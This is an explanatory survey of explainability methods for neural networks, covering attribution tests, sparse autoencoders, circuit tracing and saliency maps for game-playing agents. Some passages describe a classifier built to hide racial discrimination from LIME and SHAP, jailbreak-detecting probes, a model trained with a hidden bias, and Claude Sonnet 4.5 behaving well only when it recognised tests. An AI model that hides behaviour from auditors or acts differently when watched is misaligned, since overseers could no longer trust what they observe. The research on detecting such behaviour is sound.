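Researchers can search directly for the map with the best curves, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) used the same approach to show that a high insertion score means the kept pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular sequence of altered images. The network may produce that output through different internal computations from those it used on the original photograph.

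### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images so that the altered test images are not unfamiliar to it. If the attribution found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

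The original network classified 76.7% of intact photographs correctly. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but retraining on such images raised it to 63.5%. Only about 13 of the 76 lost percentage points therefore reflected information that a network could no longer recover.

They also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they removed the informative features.

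On three large sets of photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image, did much better.

ROAR has a serious weakness as a test of faithfulness, because it scores a retrained network rather than the one the attribution explains. For the pneumonia classifier that relies on marks at the edge of the film, a faithful map would lead ROAR to remove those marks. The retrained network might then learn to use the lungs instead and lose little accuracy, so the faithful map would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a loss, and suggest removing pixels in stages to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)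 also found that ROAR has a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is. A good ROAR score is better evidence of where the data contain useful information than of what information a given network uses.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues altered the model instead of the input. They replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and recomputed the saliency maps. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced.

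When the network's weights were randomized, gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did not. The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. An analyst could have used them to try to debug a network with random weights without noticing anything wrong.

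When the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map if they ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the map's correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. The outline comes from the last step of the formula, which multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline and so reproduces the image in the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, without this step, Integrated Gradients did respond to random weights.

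In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. Both tests can only rule methods out. A formula that turned the weights into arbitrary noise would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

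### When explanations disagree

Analysts often run several methods on the same prediction, hoping they will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 often saw the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

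The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

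Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Picard and colleagues' proof separates the same two groups. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, and the second measures how much each feature has contributed compared with zero. Both answers are correct, although they rank the features in opposite orders.

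Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with machine learning experience and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree on them. That would reduce confusion for analysts, but two methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

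A dishonest developer can also arrange for an explanation to be wrong. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by exploiting the unrealistic inputs on which LIME and SHAP run a model. They built a classifier that used a sensitive attribute, such as race, on realistic records but switched to a harmless feature when a detector flagged a record as an explainer's altered copy. LIME and SHAP mostly captured the harmless behaviour, so their explanations made a model that discriminated against real people look innocent. An auditor who can only query a model therefore has to check how realistic the queries are, especially if the model's owner has something to hide.

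### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can mislead about ordinary models, not just the deliberately deceptive ones used in the attacks. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

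Two models with a single input x show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input x = 2. Model A computes x/2. Model B computes 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. Raising x to 2.1 increases A's output to 1.05 but reduces B's to 0.9. If x were an applicant's savings and a higher output meant a better chance of a loan, saving slightly more would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B, even though savings have the same positive score in both.

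The general theorem treats the user as someone who must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second when it is true, and specificity is the probability of accepting the first when it is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

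$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks with ReLU units easily meet the second condition. The methods do work for linear models, which don't meet it.

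The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods may still do better on typical trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

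Simple questions can still be answered despite the theorems. If the user asks only about a sufficiently small change to one feature, the gradient gives the correct answer for any differentiable model, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients still don't guarantee one.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can make up for the lack of known correct attributions by building a task whose answer they know. A recent paper, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), does this with silhouettes of artificial birds that have separable parts, such as wings and a beak. Removing a part and measuring the change in the model's output gives that part's true importance. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble images the model was trained on. The researchers also turned the birds'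 outlines into time series and made a table of data with three features.

They scored each attribution by its overlap with the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match. The averages for the main methods were:

| Method | Bird silhouettes | Time series | Table of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
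| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, masks random parts of an input and gives high scores to the parts that are visible when the model's output is high. On the silhouettes, the scores varied so much from image to image that the small differences between methods mean little. A separate measure checked whether the maps scored relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones. On this measure, LIME scored 0.93 and Integrated Gradients 0.51, which is about chance level. LIME's patches help it separate the bird from the background, but its low overlap score indicates that it gave the wrong weights to the bird's parts.

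Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that two choices in their set-up may explain Kernel SHAP's very poor result on time series. They treated every time step as a separate feature, with up to 1,251 steps, and they used a small set of background data to save computation. The near-perfect gradient result also needs careful interpretation, because in the table of data a feature's "true" importance is the change in output when the feature falls by one of 100 small steps, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients measured the effect of moving each feature from zero, so its result of 0.64 may reflect this difference in what was measured more than an error.

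In other recent benchmarks, too, the best method depends on the task. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested methods on controlled tabular data and found that none was best in every setting. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaced the network with an ideal model whose output is the share of an object's pixels that are visible. With the same number of model runs, Shapley estimates came closer to the known answer when they used regions that followed the image's content than when they used regions that ignored it.

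Tests with planted answers also have limits. Removing one part at a time misses redundancy. If a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify it, removing either one alone won't show that it matters. Deleting one passage of a prompt at a time has the same problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to tests in real applications. There is little reason to trust a method on chest X-rays if it fails on cartoon birds, but success on the birds doesn't guarantee that it will work on X-rays.

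### Right for which question?

Defenders of attribution can reply that many of these failures come from using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. In the example of models A and B, Integrated Gradients correctly gave x a score of 1, because moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1 in both models. The score doesn't measure what would happen if x rose further. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the differences between methods to choices such as the baseline, the path from baseline to input and the rule for handling a missing feature. Once an analyst has fixed these choices, the attribution has a definite correct value, and a benchmark can check whether the software computes it. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with small models whose formulas are known, and defines the true attributions relative to a stated baseline.

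The reply is sound, and it explains much of the disagreement between methods. It does not justify guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depended on the model and so could not show what it had learned. It also makes attributions less useful than they look. Heatmaps are seldom presented with the question they are meant to answer, and few people want to know how a prediction differs from the prediction for a black image; a loan applicant, for example, wants to know what to change.

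To learn whether a feature affects a model's output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose a model's output cannot change faster than its input, and an analyst wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% changes the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the analyst needs about 20,000 runs to detect such an effect with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. But a bank that wants to know whether a higher income would have changed one decision can raise the income in the application and run the model again.

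## Can the inside of a deep network be read instead?

Attributions connect a network's output to its inputs without describing what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens there by examining the activations (the numbers that units produce for a given input) and the weights between layers. If it succeeded completely, an auditor could find where a loan model represents an applicant's postcode and follow that information to the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

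### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious place to start is a single unit, or neuron. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those in the early layers of image networks that respond to edges, but many are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats and pieces of program code. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They also use "feature" to mean a property that the network represents internally, such as "this word is a city", rather than an input.

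The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that each feature then cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. A feature then corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons.

Two neurons can store three features if the directions are evenly spaced, like the spokes of a wheel:

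$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so nobody could name what it represents. A later layer can still recover the features by multiplying the activations by each feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing negative sums with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the results are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each feature comes out at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the layer detects nothing.

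The scheme therefore works only when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in about one of every 10,000 inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while common ones may need cleaner directions.

Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Suppose two neurons store only two features, along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The features don't interfere, because the directions are at right angles, but both neurons respond to both features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. In either case, the analyst has to look for directions instead of individual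 neurons.

### Concepts chosen by people

One way to find a direction is to begin with a concept that people already use. Been Kim and colleagues did this in 2018 with concept activation vectors. To find the vector for "striped", an analyst runs an image network on pictures of stripes and on random pictures, records the activations of one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector v points from the random side of the boundary towards the striped side. The analyst then calculates how the score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if the activations a moved a little in that direction:

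$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

Here h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. Kim and colleagues reported the share of zebra pictures for which S was positive. Any collection of pictures yields a vector, so they compared this share with the shares they got using randomly chosen collections.

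This kind of answer is easier to use than a heatmap that highlights a zebra's flank, but it depends on the example pictures. If the striped pictures mostly show animals outdoors, the vector may partly represent grass. The method also finds only the concepts somebody thought to test.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, build concepts into the network. For a knee X-ray, one part of the model predicts concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and another part predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see the new prediction. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training images. An ordinary deep network still predicts the concepts, so only the step from concepts to severity is readable.

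Even that part can mislead, because of leakage. The concept scores are usually probabilities, and their exact values can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose "bone spurs" is the only concept, and engineers train both parts of the model together. The network might learn to score knees with spurs at 0.9 when the arthritis is severe and 0.8 when it is mild. Both scores mean "spurs present", so the concept predictions look perfect, but the second part can use the difference to predict severity. The explanation "severe, because of bone spurs" would then be unfaithful. A doctor who corrects a score to 1 would also erase the hidden signal, which could make the prediction worse.

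Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the second part allows much less leakage. It tends to reduce accuracy when the listed concepts omit something that matters for the diagnosis, but the size of the drop indicates how much the model was relying on information outside those concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for directions without a list of concepts. An SAE is a small network that an analyst trains on the activations x from one layer of a larger network. It converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

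$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most feature strengths to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature.

The example with two neurons and three features shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose an SAE has already learned the three directions and receives the activations (1, 0). The true strengths are 1, 0 and 0, but strengths of 2, 1 and 1 also reconstruct the activations perfectly, because the three directions add up to zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the true strengths and 0.4 for the false ones.

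The penalty also means that the trained SAE will underestimate the strength of feature 1, because lowering it from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, changes the SAE design to reduce such side effects. The penalty also favors merging features that often occur together. Using features 1 and 2 separately adds a penalty of 0.2, but an SAE with room for a fourth direction could represent the pair as a single feature with a penalty of 0.1, even though the network was built from separate features.

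By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters and labelling each one by the texts that activated it most. Nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They reasoned that a detector based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

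The rival method was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the activations, much like the one that produces a concept vector. Smith and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained a harmful request disguised by a new jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). Others looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

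The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training prompts. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

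One possible explanation for this result is that the model has no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts. SAEs also helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended in a bracket. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also used SAEs to find such faults, but simple methods gave similar results, and adding SAEs did not consistently improve its classifiers. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues wrote that a growing number of negative results cast doubt on whether SAEs recover meaningful features.

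### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't explain an output unless we also know how the features affect each other. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), introduced a way to draw these connections for a single prompt to a language model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The researchers trained a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has only a few features active at a time, but it learns to approximate an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations at one point.

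Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read than the original but less accurate. On prompts where an 18-layer test model was right without being very confident, the replacement produced the same next token half the time. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The output then matches exactly, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

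$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. If another feature contributes 0.4 and an error node 0.6, the total is 2, and the 30% from the error node has no readable source. An attribution graph shows every contribution as an arrow, forming paths from the prompt's tokens to the output. Even short prompts can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential ones and people group similar features by hand.

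*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph contained a two-step route, in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", as if the model had partly memorised the answer.

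A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test this graph, the researchers intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph alone, because the graph predicted the effect of a change before anyone had made it.

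Another graph concerned a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They call this planning, and they found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Other researchers have also reported planning inside game-playing agents.

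The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even there, the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe several causes of failure:

- **Attention.** The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude picks option B as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows a feature that marks B as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945.
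- **Missing features.** On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.
- **Features that are too narrow.** Twelve prompts led Claude to say "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve.

The interventions also only partly support the graphs. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the 18-layer model. But when the researchers made the same change to the replacement model and the original, the differences between the two grew from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for the next few steps than for a long chain of them.

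These gaps matter most for audits. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden bias, then found that suppressing the features linked to that bias cut the probability of the model adding a rhyme about the task after a poem from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing in a search would be only modest evidence of safety, since the method could easily miss the important computation.

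Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the technique available for models with public weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that also take images, though human experts must still reduce each graph to a readable circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections has little opportunity to mix unrelated features.

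The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do a simple task. They deleted nodes by fixing them at their average activation, and kept deleting as long as the model could still do the task well. Across 20 tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

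Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly, which is a more specific prediction than most explanations in this field have made. Gao and colleagues tested it, and the full model failed as predicted, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

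Training sparse models is extremely inefficient, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best ordinary models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is already difficult. Preliminary experiments linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that researchers could read the sparse model in place of the ordinary one.

A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually yield smaller circuits but found a flaw in how the researchers extract them. It tested the method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Deleting nodes still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. Deleting nodes can evidently create a behaviour as well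 as isolate one the model already has.

The replication also tested sentences about two people, where the right pronoun, "him" or "her", depended on the first person. Every sentence used for the deletion paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, one full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many circuits extracted from it gave that pronoun a probability of almost zero. Deletion tests for saliency maps have a similar problem with unfamiliar images. The replication filled deleted nodes with zeros rather than averages, and its author suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the extraction and doesn't settle whether sparse training is a good idea.

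### One network, many circuits

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two give the same answers but pass through different intermediate results, so they are different explanations of how a network works.

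The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible part of it on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

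Interventions did not single out one correct algorithm. In the reverse approach, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate results. They then changed those results in both the algorithm and the network and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements. The successful swap of Texas for California therefore shows that the "Texas" features matter in the way the graph predicted, but not that the graph is the only correct description.

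When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but going beyond four functions made no significant difference. Large language models also do many things at once, so their circuits may be better constrained than those in these networks, but nobody has shown that they are.

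Choosing the smallest circuit is an unsatisfying remedy. One extra node is a poor reason to reject a different explanation, and in the experiments, choosing by size still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for every part of the network, with a reason given for anything left out. Alternatively, researchers could stop requiring a single explanation and ask only whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

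### Full understanding or useful tools?

That choice now divides the field. Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends judging each method on a proxy task, whose measurable result tracks progress on a real problem. The team regrets spending much of 2024 on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful.

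The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual checks found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Nanda notes that this simple method was more effective than complex ones. The direction is closely related to a concept vector, and the researchers could use it without knowing how the rest of the model worked.

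In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models defends the goal of fully understanding networks. The researcher compares partial tools to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working when models change. The researcher counts the small circuits in sparse models as progress, but concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

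A sceptic who replied to the essay doubts the goal can be reached, because large models contain too much detail for one person to keep in mind. Even a single answer about a model, on this view, requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. A supporter replied that partial tools can achieve only a limited amount. If developers train a model against a warning signal from such a tool, the model may learn to avoid triggering the signal instead of learning to avoid the behaviour.

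On present evidence, the pragmatic position is stronger for problems with known examples. Engineers can collect and label harmful prompts, then measure whether a linear probe detects them, without knowing the true circuit. They cannot test a probe this way on models that successfully conceal their aims, because they have no confirmed cases to label. Full reverse-engineering would be most valuable for such models, but Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for these failures.

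## Which parts of what an agent sees explain what it does?

An agent that plays a video game from screen images uses the same kind of network as an image classifier, so researchers first explained agents with the same kind of heatmap. A classifier's heatmap explains a label, but an agent's network may output action probabilities, an estimate of the return, or both, so the analyst has to choose which output to explain.

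### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that played games for the Atari 2600 console. Each agent's network had an actor, which gives every action a probability, and a critic, which estimates the return. To test whether a patch of the screen I matters, the researchers blurred it:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

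Here A is a blurred copy of the whole screen, M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen spot and fades around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A blurred ball leaves the agent less sure where the ball is, without adding the sharp edges of a grey square. The saliency of the patch is the change in u, the raw scores that the network turns into action probabilities:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

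If blurring changes the scores of three actions from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 3), the saliency is (1 + 0 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives a heatmap for the actor. Replacing the action scores u with the critic's estimate of the expected return gives a heatmap for the critic.

In Pong, one agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability, since a fixed series of moves would win the point every time. From watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, good agents open a tunnel so that the ball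 bounces around behind the wall. The critic's map began to highlight the site of a tunnel within a few frames and kept highlighting it for the next 70.

The researchers also tested the maps in a case where the answer was known. They added "hint" pixels at the top of the screen that showed which action an expert agent would take, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received useless random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but could clearly do so from the maps in all three games. Blurring can evidently find a strong cue in one place. The test gives less support to accounts of strategy, such as the one about Pong, because a strategy has no location on the screen.

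### Saliency for one action

In the example with three actions, most of the saliency comes from the third action, which the agent did not prefer. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem this causes in a chess position where the program Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a method that compares whole policies also highlights that pawn.

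Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), makes two corrections. For specificity, it measures the chosen action â relative to the alternatives, using the softmax function to turn action values into shares:

$$P(s, \hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

Here s′ is the state with the feature removed. If every action loses the same value, Δp is 0. For relevance, SARFA computes the shares again for the other actions alone and measures how much they change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The saliency is low if either part is low:

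$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 2 and two alternatives have values of 1 and −6. Removing different pieces might have these effects:

| Piece removed | New values of the three moves | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −2, −9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight that supports the trap | −2, 1, −6 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.81 |
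| Pawn | 2, 1, 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

An earlier method subtracts the chosen move's new value from its old one, so it would give the queen and the knight nearly equal scores of 3 and 4.

Whether an explanation should include the pawn depends on the question it answers. The pawn has no role in the trap, but without it the third move would be as good as the chosen one, so it is part of the reason the program chose the trap over that move. SARFA is better suited to explaining why a move works than why the agent chose it over a particular alternative.

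SARFA's maps matched the pieces that experts marked as important in 100 chess puzzles better than earlier maps did, and players solved more puzzles with the help of SARFA's maps. Neither test measures faithfulness. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can miss pieces that matter only together, because it removes one piece at a time. They also note that it cannot show that an empty square was important, because it never adds a piece. They had to exclude some removals that produced impossible positions, such as a board without a king.

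Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested faithfulness directly. They compared five methods, including SARFA and the blur method, on agents whose networks output action values. An action's value depends on both how good the state is and how the action compares with the alternatives. If two actions are worth 50 and 49, nearly all of each number reflects the state, and only the difference bears on the choice. They therefore ran the insertion test on both the action's value and its advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's value. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two, so a map that shows why a state is promising may not show why the agent chose an action.

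They also replaced the trained weights with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for image classifiers. The blur method's maps depended much less on the output layer than the maps from a similar method that covers patches instead of blurring them. The output layer turns what the network has detected into action values, so maps that hardly depend on it reveal little about why the agent chooses one action over another.

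### Testing the stories drawn from heatmaps

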